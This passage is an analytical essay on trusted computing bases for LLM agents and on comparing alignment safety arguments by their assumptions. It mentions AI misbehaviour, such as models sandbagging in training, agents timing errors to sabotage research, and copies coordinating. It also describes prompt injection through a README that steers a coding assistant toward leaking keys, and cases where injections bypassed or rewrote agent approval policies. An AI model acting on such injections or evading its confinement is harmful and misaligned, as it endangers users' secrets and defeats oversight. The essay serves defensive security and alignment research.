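In the simplest version of this assistant, only the model's judgement limits what text in the README can cause to run on the command line. The model is therefore in the TCB by Wagner's test. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about many existing agents. It calls the resulting TCB probabilistic because the same prompt can produce different answers, and training a model never to do something only makes it unlikely. The paper compares the model with the no-execute bit, a hardware feature that prevents a processor from running data as if it were code. The bit works every time, and memory defences depend on that reliability.

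If a model refuses 99 percent of unauthorised requests, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can do better by using optimization to search for harmless-looking text that works. Nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a policy, and Christodorescu and colleagues think that building provable defences on such a component may be impossible.

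A language model is hard to trust because it lacks a precise specification and a limit on its failure rate that holds even when someone is searching for failures. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, points out that conventional TCBs also rely on probabilities. An attacker might guess a cryptographic key, but cryptographers can show that the chance is tiny as long as certain mathematical problems are hard. Removing the randomness from a model doesn't solve the problem, because a model that always gives the same answer to the same input can still take a forbidden action if an attacker changes the wording of that input.

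Christodorescu and colleagues define the TCB as "a component or assumption that cannot be influenced by the attacker". Including assumptions brings the TCB closer to the assumption count for alignment methods. Read literally, though, the definition would exclude the coding assistant's model, which an attacker can influence through the README. Yet Christodorescu and colleagues put such models in the TCB. Wagner's terms avoid this contradiction because a model can be trusted without being trustworthy.

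### Taking the model out

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, want to remove the model from the TCB. In their design, the model can only propose actions from a fixed list, such as retrieving a document or sending an email. A separate program, which contains no language model, then applies an authorisation function:

σ(action, parameters, context) = allow or deny

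The context includes the user's identity and labels that record where each piece of data came from. If the answer is "allow", another trusted program turns the proposal into a real command.

The README could still lead the coding assistant's model to propose the malicious download. But if the policy allows downloads only from a list of approved sites, σ returns "deny" and the download is blocked. Bhattarai and Vu also suggest a rule that would protect the secret keys, under which an agent that has just read something untrusted cannot open confidential files until the user confirms.

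They prove that if σ is correct and every action must pass through it, no output from the model can cause a denied action. The result follows almost directly from the conditions, so the hard part is meeting them.

They also argue that training alone could never provide such a guarantee. The model receives its owner's instructions and strangers' text in a single stream and can tell them apart only by their content, which an attacker can imitate. Their proof sketch concludes that some text will have a nonzero chance of fooling the model, but that chance could in principle be as small as the chance of guessing a cryptographic key. The better reason to prefer the separate program is that people can examine its code and establish what it will refuse.

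*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also places the model outside the TCB. Its security argument is meant to hold for any model, including one with a hidden backdoor or bad aims, so the parts that confine the model must withstand deliberate attacks by it. This approach is close to Anderson's original problem, with the model in place of the malicious user, and to Ghosn and Kogias's proposal to guarantee limits on what code can do.

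In incidents during 2026, AI agents under test reached real computer systems that the testers had assumed they were isolated from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes such failures to incomplete protections and denies that they prove containment impossible. That is reasonable, but the claim that a sandbox isolates the agent remains an unverified assumption until someone has tested the sandbox against a model at least as capable as the one it will hold.

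Dehghantanha and Homayoun seem to treat the model as both trusted and untrusted. They count its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) as part of the TCB, but they also call the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output the system must check. These statements are consistent if they concern different attackers. Someone who replaces the weights can change everything the assistant does, while someone who edits a README influences only the sessions in which the assistant reads it.

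Still, if the checks on output can confine every model, they can confine one with altered weights. The weights then don't need to be in the TCB for the rules those checks enforce, but they do for everything else the programmer wants, such as correct code.

### What has to be trusted instead

A TCB that excludes the agent's model can still be large. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, describe an operating system for agents in which every message, memory and action passes through a security layer. They exclude the agent's own model from the TCB but acknowledge that two other language models are inside it. One screens incoming text for attempts to manipulate the agent, and the other judges whether a doubtful action fits the user's goal. They also concede that the TCB is large and that they have not minimized it.

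The screening model reads the same README as the assistant, so the same attacker can try to fool it. Zou and colleagues limit the damage by giving the agent only the permissions that every party allows:

*S*(effective) = *S*(developer) ∩ *S*(operator) ∩ *S*(context)

Suppose the developer allows the coding assistant to read files, write files and use the network, the operator allows only reading and writing, and the current context allows only reading. The assistant can then only read files. A fooled language model might set the context's permissions too broadly, but it could not restore the network access that the operator withheld.

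Their list includes only the part of the operating system that enforces these permissions. On Linux, this part runs inside the monolithic kernel. Zou and colleagues assume that nobody compromises the kernel, which in practice adds all of its code to the TCB.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) gives a more complete list of the trusted base for a prototype that runs agents. It includes the Python interpreter, the database, the host operating system, any administrator who can edit the database, and any person whose approval the system accepts. If the optional graphical interface is switched on, the list also includes all the software it is built from.

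Applied to the coding assistant, the definitions give these results:

| Source | Parts the programmer must trust | Where the assistant's model stands |
|---|---|---|
| Christodorescu and colleagues | The model, with the hardware and operating system beneath it | Inside |
| Bhattarai and Vu | A parser for proposals, the policy engine, the data-flow checker, the programs that run the tools, and an audit log | Outside |
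| Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Model weights, system prompt, sandbox and output checks, the store of secret keys, and any private document index | Weights inside, output untrusted |
| *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | Operating system, sandbox, policy, the monitor that applies it, and data labels if used | Outside |
| Zou and colleagues | An identity registry, a local security program, three connecting programs, the kernel's enforcement code, cryptography, and two other language models | Outside |
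| Zhang | The runtime and its tool providers, Python, the database, the operating system, and the programmer herself when she approves an action | Outside |

The entries differ too much for their number to mean much. The five parts in Bhattarai and Vu's list run on an operating system that the list omits, while Zhang includes the operating system and the interpreter. Counting entries would therefore make the less complete list look safer.

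A policy can also be wrong even if the program applies it perfectly. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code once required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but mistakenly exempted a common network command. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how an attacker could use that command to leak secret keys. In another coding agent, Amp, the model could edit the settings file that listed which commands needed no approval, so a prompt injection could change the policy.

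Writing a good policy is hard because each request needs a different one. If a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in a project's issue tracker, the agent needs permission only to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write to the page, but it may already have read hostile text. Nobody can write rules by hand for every request, and if a language model writes them, the TCB again includes a language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for a way to verify that the formal rules match the user's words, but those words are ambiguous, so any automatic check is uncertain.

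Controlling where data goes is similarly difficult. Because a language model mixes everything it reads, any output may depend on all of it. Once the coding assistant has read both the README and the secret keys, everything it writes counts as untrusted and secret. Strict rules would then stop it from running its own commands or sending anything out. Zou and colleagues try to avoid this by labelling each remembered item according to the sources that support it. They acknowledge that an attacker could make sources hard to tell apart and so get an item labelled as more trustworthy than it is.

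### Measured security and lost usefulness

Only two of these groups report measurements of their own designs. Bhattarai and Vu instead set targets, including no forbidden actions, fewer than 5 percent of actions wrongly blocked, and a drop in task success of less than 10 percent. Zou and colleagues leave a full test of security and speed for later work.

Zhang reports that the prototype completed all 33 tasks in its main evaluation safely, with no unauthorised effects or wrongful refusals in the 119 cases that tested for each. Even if those cases were a random sample of what attackers try, 0 failures in 119 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.5 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Zhang also reports 42 runs with a real language model. Twelve tested complete workflows, and all were safe and successful. The other 30 compared two ways of presenting tools to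 the model, which got 13 of 15 runs fully right with each. Zhang warns against treating these figures as general rates. They also include no comparison with an unprotected agent, so they can't show how much the protection reduces the agent's usefulness.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) makes such a comparison. Its design, AgentSandbox, keeps the user's personal data with one long-lived agent. For each task, this agent creates a temporary agent that receives only the data it needs, and filters check what passes between the temporary agent and everything else. Zhang, Su and colleagues assume that the user's own agent is benign, so the model stays inside the TCB.

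They tested the design with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. The attack was a planted message telling the agent to carry out a malicious task first. These are the averages across the four kinds of task:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 58.8% | 44.4% |
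| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 85.7% | 68.3% | 27.3% |
| Marking the user's request with delimiters | 75.7% | 66.5% | 28.0% |
| Removing tools the task doesn't need | 71.2% | 60.1% | 8.9% |
| Stopping when a detector suspects an injection | 36.6% | 18.5% | 6.8% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 65.0% | 4.3% |

AgentSandbox stopped about nine tenths of the attacks that had worked on the undefended agent, and the agent still completed almost as many tasks when there was no attack. The detector was nearly as secure but made the agent close to useless. Without an attack, AgentSandbox's completion rate was lower than the undefended agent's on office tasks (70 percent, down from 77.5) but higher on travel tasks (80 percent, up from 75).

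In the main comparison, the researchers used one style of attack and did not adapt it to each defence, so a determined attacker might do better. Bhattarai and Vu would also object to the remaining 4 percent, since they argue that even a 5 percent success rate is not reassuring when one success can expose a password.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a measure that doesn't require attacking the system. They draw the system as a graph and count the fewest steps from an untrusted input to a privileged action. In the unprotected coding assistant there are two steps, from the README to the model and from the model to the command line. Adding a check between the model and the command line makes it three, whether the check is a thoroughly tested policy engine or a word filter that anyone can evade. The attack-surface score also fails to distinguish strong checks from weak ones.

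### Permitted actions and the model's aims

A well-built system of this kind can guarantee that certain actions and data flows never happen. For example, it might prevent the coding assistant from opening the key file or contacting an unknown website, whatever instructions the README contains. No such system can guarantee that the actions it allows are wise or well meant. Bhattarai and Vu point out that a user who may send emails can send harmful ones, and that a model's goals are separate from its permissions. Zou and colleagues classify a poor decision that breaks no rule as a reliability problem rather than a security violation.

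The coding assistant must be allowed to write code to do its job. It could write a login page with a subtle security hole, by mistake or on purpose, using only permitted edits to a permitted file. The programmer might later install that page on a public server, outside the sandbox. A stricter policy could stop the assistant from touching login code, but the programmer would then have to write it herself. The model can be outside the TCB when the goal is to keep the keys on the computer, but when the goal is to produce sound code, it is inside under all six definitions unless someone else can check the code well enough to catch its flaws.

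This is why confinement is poor evidence of alignment. Suppose the assistant runs for a year behind a perfect policy engine and the keys never leave the machine. That outcome is equally likely whether the model is well-meaning or tried to steal the keys every day, so it should not change anyone's estimate of which model they have. The same outcome behind a weaker engine would be better evidence, because an attempted theft might have succeeded.

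The refused proposals are more informative. Bhattarai and Vu's audit log records each denial along with the data labels that led to it. If the assistant requested the key file after reading the malicious README, the likely explanation would be prompt injection. If it requested the file repeatedly with no hostile text in its input, its developers would have reason to suspect the model itself. A log without denials is much weaker evidence in the model's favour, because a model that can predict which actions the system will refuse can avoid proposing them.

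## When a shorter list of assumptions means a safer method

The lengths of the six lists of trusted parts for the coding assistant did not show which design was safest, because some lists were short only because they were incomplete. Safety arguments for alignment methods have the same problem. In one situation, though, the shorter list is certainly better, whatever the assumptions are about and however they depend on one another.

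### When one list contains the other

Suppose method A is safe if every assumption in a set *S* is true, and method B is safe if every assumption in a set *T* is true. *T* contains all of *S* and at least one assumption more. A's assumptions are then at least as likely to hold as B's:

1. Whenever every assumption in *T* is true, every assumption in *S* is true, because *S* is part of *T*.
2. Therefore P(all of *T* true) ≤ P(all of *S* true).

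The proof doesn't require the assumptions to be independent. The two probabilities are equal only if B's extra assumptions are practically certain to hold whenever those in *S* do. Manadhata and Wing's theorem on attack surfaces also depends on containment.

The proof also works if B's assumptions imply A's without containing them word for word. "Raters can spot bad behaviour in any kind of work" implies "raters can spot bad behaviour in computer code", so an argument that needs only the statement about code is at least as good. Comparing assumptions by implication also helps when authors divide their assumptions differently, because splitting one sentence into four changes the count but not what the assumptions imply.

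A shorter list of assumptions does not necessarily mean a safer method when only some of the assumptions need to hold, as with redundant safeguards. Adding a second, independent safeguard makes the list longer but harm less likely. To compare methods, the reader therefore needs to know both what each argument assumes and whether all of its assumptions must hold or one is enough.

A system may behave well even if one of its developers' assumptions is false, so the probability that all the assumptions are true is only a lower limit on the probability that the system is safe. The two safety arguments being compared must also cover the same job and the same harms. A method for answering mathematics questions in a locked room can need fewer assumptions than a method for running a company, mostly because it does less.

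### Why a bare count misleads

If neither list contains the other, we can't tell much about which method is safer from the number of assumptions without knowing their probabilities. Two independent assumptions that are each 90 percent likely to be true have an 81 percent chance of both being true. Five independent assumptions that are each 99 percent likely have a 95 percent chance of all being true, and that chance falls below 81 percent only when there are at least 21 of them.

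Independence isn't what produces this result. Whatever the dependence between assumptions with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance that all are true lies between two limits:

1 − Σ(1 − *p*ᵢ) ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest *p*ᵢ

The probability that both of the 90 percent assumptions hold is between 80 and 90 percent. For all five of the 99 percent assumptions it is between 95 and 99 percent, so the longer list is more likely to hold in full in every case.

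Safety engineers call the lower limit the sum of doubts. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied it to part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this part, the developer argues that people would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the AI model offline within seven days. The argument consists of three claims with direct evidence and four statements that connect evidence and claims. To be 95 percent confident in the conclusion, the developer needs about 99.3 percent confidence in each of these seven components. Barrett and colleagues write that the lower limit assumes the claims are independent, but it holds however the claims depend on one another.

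They expect 99.3 percent to be extremely hard to reach for any of the seven, and the full safety case is much larger. This is the best numerical argument for short lists. If every assumption is about equally doubtful, each additional one substantially lowers confidence in the whole case, but assumptions in alignment are far from equally doubtful.

Safety engineers have tried plain counting too. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal by Goodenough and colleagues to record how many of the known doubts about an argument its authors have resolved, as "x out of y". Confidence increases with each resolved doubt, but the method doesn't define by how much. Two arguments could both score eight out of ten even if the doubts left in one concern only paperwork and those left in the other include whether the model is deceiving its developers. *Assurance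 2.0* (2020) proposes adding up the significance of the remaining doubts instead.

In alignment research, Dung and Mai come close to ranking methods by their number of failure modes. They call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because these methods have "the lowest number of failure modes". But in their table, representation engineering has two definite weaknesses, the same number as iterated amplification.

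A more cautious way to read the same table is by inclusion, which ranks one technique above another only if the other has all the same weaknesses and more. This definitely orders only five of the 21 possible pairs. For example, human feedback has both of representation engineering's weaknesses, plus three others. Human feedback and debate have five definite weaknesses each, but neither set contains the other, because debate is vulnerable to collusion but not to models that learn early to pretend, and the reverse is true of human feedback.

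Even the five ordered pairs depend on the table being complete. Dung and Mai chose general weaknesses and left out weaknesses specific to one family of techniques. They mention elsewhere that representation engineering might fail if dangerous behaviour isn't linked to stable patterns inside the model. Human feedback doesn't rely on such patterns, so adding this weakness to the table would undo three of the five orderings.

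### What makes size useful for code

The size of a trusted computing base is a crude but informative measure because software has four properties that safety arguments for alignment methods mostly lack. First, engineers who agree on where the boundary lies get the same count. Second, estimates of flaws per thousand lines differ by a factor of about ten, while the systems being compared can differ in size by a factor of thousands. Third, the processor enforces the boundary, so code outside it can't interfere with code inside. Fourth, people can verify the trusted part once it is small enough.

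The number of assumptions counted for a method depends on how its argument is described. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed published argument for debate, rests its case on four key claims. Its introduction lists the requirements differently, as a low-stakes setting and three further assumptions, and its full diagrams divide the same argument into more than twenty labelled claims.

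Assumptions also have no equivalent of a flaw rate, because nobody has a record of how often assumptions of a given kind turn out to be false. The kinds are also very different. "This proof checker has no bugs" and "human judges make few systematic errors" each take up one line in a list, but an engineer could settle the first in weeks, while psychologists may never settle the second.

A safety argument can depend on facts missing from its list of assumptions, and no hardware prevents this. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, cite a long-standing criticism that such arguments often omit important threats and that evaluators may not notice. An inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that evaluators would concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues want independent experts to write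 a risk case for an AI system alongside the developer's safety case. Buhl and colleagues add claims that nothing has been missed, which red teams would test. Stating such a claim is honest, but it is an assumption about everything left off the list, so there is no limit to what it covers.

The last condition fails because shortening a statement doesn't make it easier to prove. Anderson wanted a small reference monitor so that people could check all of it. Reducing a safety argument to the single statement "the judges are reliable" doesn't make the judges easier to check. Being small helps only when the thing assumed is code or mathematics, as some of it is in proof-based plans.

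### Three methods compared

Training on human ratings, debate and proof-based plans differ enough to test whether inclusion or counting can rank real alignment methods.

Dung and Mai name two strong assumptions behind training on human ratings. The raters must recognise good performance, and the reward model, a separate model that learns to predict ratings so that people don't have to rate every answer, must represent the raters' preferences faithfully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the second assumption often fails because the methods of the time learned things that accompany high ratings instead of the reasons for them. Clymer and colleagues add that any argument from good behaviour needs reliable tests and a system that keeps behaving the same way once people use it.

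Buhl and colleagues designed their argument for a narrower case, in which an AI company uses an agent slightly more capable than people to do AI research in an offline data centre. The agent works for about 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends out something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

The developers train this agent by debate. One debater breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They pursue a single line of argument down to a question that a person, or a model imitating one, can judge. Skilled debaters should foresee where each line would lead, so the result of one line is evidence of what a complete debate would have shown, much as a single game of Go is evidence of who is the better player. The argument then makes four claims:

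1. Training has taught the debaters to play about as well as possible.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The first claim fails if the model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule this out and call it a major gap. The second claim fails if a debater can win with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can find with the computing power available. It also fails if the judges have systematic biases, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be one of the hardest problems. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong argument for alignment this way.

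*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a proof-based method with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. For a self-driving car, the specification might be a set of traffic and collision rules, and the world model a description of the car, the road and the other drivers.

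A program of only a few hundred lines can check such a proof, even if finding it takes a very capable AI system. The developer doesn't have to trust the system that found the proof, just as seL4's developers don't have to trust their compiler. By TCB size, this checker would look much better than a microkernel.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write an accurate enough world model by hand for a plan that affects people or the economy, so AI would have to write or learn much of it. They calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering *n* steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error of 1 in 1,000 per step, a proof about a thousand-step plan guarantees only 37 percent confidence, even if the proof checker is perfect. Raising that to 99 percent would take a model that is wrong about once in 100,000 steps.

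Dalrymple describes his own plan of this kind in *A list of core AI safety problems*. The plan adds a secure computing environment to hold the AI system that searches for plans, and international limits on computing power so that nobody else deploys something unsafe first. He agreed with a reader who suggested that the world-modelling framework was the hard part.

The table restates the three lists in common terms, which takes some judgement. "Yes" means the argument depends on the assumption. The entry on secure computers for the proof-based plan comes from Dalrymple's version of that plan.

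| Assumption | Human ratings | Debate | Proof-based plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers have identified every unacceptable outcome | yes | yes | yes |
| A model that imitates people's judgements does so accurately | yes | yes | no |
| The system doesn't hold back or pretend during training | yes | yes | no |
| The computers that confine the system are secure | no | yes | yes |
| People can judge whole answers | yes | no | no |
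| Good behaviour in training and tests carries over to use | yes | no | no |
| People can judge the small questions that end a debate | no | yes | no |
| No debater can win with a flaw that neither side can find | no | yes | no |
| Further training during use keeps errors rare | no | yes | no |
| Rare errors can't add up to a disaster | no | yes | no |
| The world model covers every effect that matters | no | no | yes |
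| A formal specification describes the unacceptable outcomes correctly | no | no | yes |
| The proof checker is correct | no | no | yes |

No method's list of assumptions includes another's, so we can't rank any two of them by inclusion. Only training on ratings needs people to judge whole answers, only debate needs to rule out undetectable flaws, and only the proof-based plan needs a world model.

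Counting assumptions ranks the methods poorly. Human ratings and the proof-based plan tie at five assumptions, and debate comes last with eight. But researchers proposed debate because people can't judge whole answers from a system more capable than they are. Debate assumes only that people can judge a small part of an answer, which is a weaker assumption because anyone who can judge the whole can presumably judge a part. It also adds other assumptions, and whether it is worthwhile depends on whether those are true. The evidence is mixed. According to Buhl and colleagues, experiments as of 2025 had shown that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information the judge lacks, but not reliably otherwise.

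The list for human ratings is also misleadingly short because it omits the developers' beliefs about the world, which are implicit in the training data. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every strategy for making AI safe depends on such beliefs, and that a world model only makes them explicit. Similarly, Dalrymple proposes limits on computing power to address a danger that every careful developer faces, whatever their method, but his method would do worse in a count because he wrote the danger down.

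Some assumptions don't belong in a safety count, because their failure makes a system less useful without making it dangerous. The debate protocol Buhl and colleagues have in mind works only on questions where small changes in the probabilities don't change the final answer, and the system gives no answer to other questions. When one reader doubted that anyone could verify a plan against a realistic world model, Dalrymple replied that one can calculate sound limits on the risk, though they may be too loose to justify confidence in a plan. The plan would then stay "in the box", and the project would fail without doing harm.

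Asking how someone could check each assumption is more informative than counting the assumptions. People can read a few hundred lines of proof checker. They can partly verify a secure computing environment and measure how well a model imitates human judges. Nobody yet knows how to show that a capable model isn't holding back in training, or that a world model has left nothing out. By this standard, debate and the proof-based plan each have at least one serious gap. Training on ratings can't show that the model isn't holding back, and it also relies on an assumption that fails as systems become more capable.

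### What a stronger search changes

A probability such as 99 percent can describe either confidence in a claim or how often the claim holds. A 99 percent chance that a cipher is unbreakable describes confidence in a claim that allows no exceptions. But if raters are right 99 percent of the time, they are wrong in 1 percent of cases, and a capable optimizer may find those cases.

Suppose one flaw appears on 1 in 100 inputs and another on 1 in a million. After 100 random tries, someone has a 63 percent chance of having hit the common flaw and a 0.01 percent chance of having hit the rare one. After ten million tries, they have almost certainly hit both, so the rare flaw has become as serious as the common one. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and that users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

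Shortening the list of assumptions helps less when the search for exceptions is very strong. Suppose every assumption in a safety argument has some exception, and a weak search has an independent 1 percent chance of finding each one. The argument fails 4.9 percent of the time with five such assumptions and 2.0 percent with two, so cutting the list is well worth doing. If a strong search has a 99 percent chance of finding each exception, the argument still fails 99.99 percent of the time with two assumptions, so cutting the list from five to two gains almost nothing. Against a strong enough search, safety depends on whether any assumption with exceptions remains, much as a microkernel with five flaws may still be unsafe until its developers remove the last one.

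A formal specification has this problem too. Developers often can't define "harm" and have to use a measurable substitute. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute may match people's judgement in ordinary situations but diverge from it once a system optimizes for the substitute. Stronger systems need more accurate specifications. One reader of Dalrymple's list asked how anyone could formally exclude an AI system that uses persuasion to make people "effectively insane", since that seems to require defining a good argument. Dalrymple answered that his design would accept only descriptive claims about whether a plan meets the specification, and that the world model would leave human behaviour largely open, which should steer the search away from propaganda. The reader wasn't convinced that the system could still do useful work under this design.

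Buhl and colleagues instead allow errors but limit the damage. They can't tell where the judges will be wrong, so they assume that each remaining error is the worst one the agent could make. They then argue that sabotaging the research would take more bad actions than the agent can get away with in one run.

That calculation depends on how the errors are spread. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1 percent, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The average run has 10. If errors occur independently, the chance of 30 or more in one run is below 1 in a million. But an agent that can save its errors for the runs that matter could take 30 bad actions in a third of all runs and still average 10, so a low error rate alone doesn't show that the agent is safe. Buhl and colleagues rely on resetting the data centre and on continued training to prevent the agent from coordinating its errors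 across runs, though they concede that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

### What developers can still use

Writing down a method's assumptions is useful even if counting them isn't. Outsiders can challenge an assumption only if they can see it, which is one reason Dalrymple and colleagues give for making world models explicit. They also want developers to monitor the system for signs that the world model is wrong, and to have a backup ready where switching the system off would be dangerous, as it would be for a self-driving car in traffic. If developers list their assumptions before training, they can still change the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for justifying a system after its developers have built it, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards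 throughout a system's life.

Inclusion is most useful for comparing versions of one method, because the versions share most of their assumptions. If a developer removes an assumption and adds none, the new argument is at least as good as the old one, and nobody has to estimate a probability.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a change of this kind. The world model can allow a set of possible human reactions instead of predicting a single one, and the proof must then cover every reaction in the set. This assumes less about how people will react, so the safety argument improves. However, a proof may be harder to find, or may not exist even for a plan that would have been safe.

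Many changes that remove one assumption add another. In some forms of debate, cross-examination lets one debater catch the other using a word in different senses in different parts of an argument. The protocol that Buhl and colleagues prefer is meant to defeat obfuscated arguments, but it lacks this protection. Each form avoids an assumption that the other needs, so we can't rank them by checking whether one list of assumptions contains the other. Buhl and colleagues hope that researchers can combine the two. A protocol with both protections would be a clear improvement, as long as combining them required no new assumption.

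The security practice of making a part small enough to verify also applies to alignment methods, but only to some of their parts. These include the proof checker and whole tasks for which the specification and the world model are both small. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that provably stops working after a set time. Neither would align a general AI system, but each would replace a doubtful assumption about one danger with something people can check.

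Verifying the easiest part may not help much. Suppose a developer is 99 percent confident in the proof checker and 80 percent confident in the world model, and the two are independent. Proving the checker correct would raise confidence that both are right from 79.2 to 80 percent. Raising confidence in the world model to 90 percent would instead raise it to 89.1 percent. Barrett and colleagues recommend choosing which doubt to work on by how much it affects overall confidence and the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be justified, and how much effort it would take to resolve. Developers may estimate these factors poorly, but counting assumptions would give the checker and the world model equal priority.
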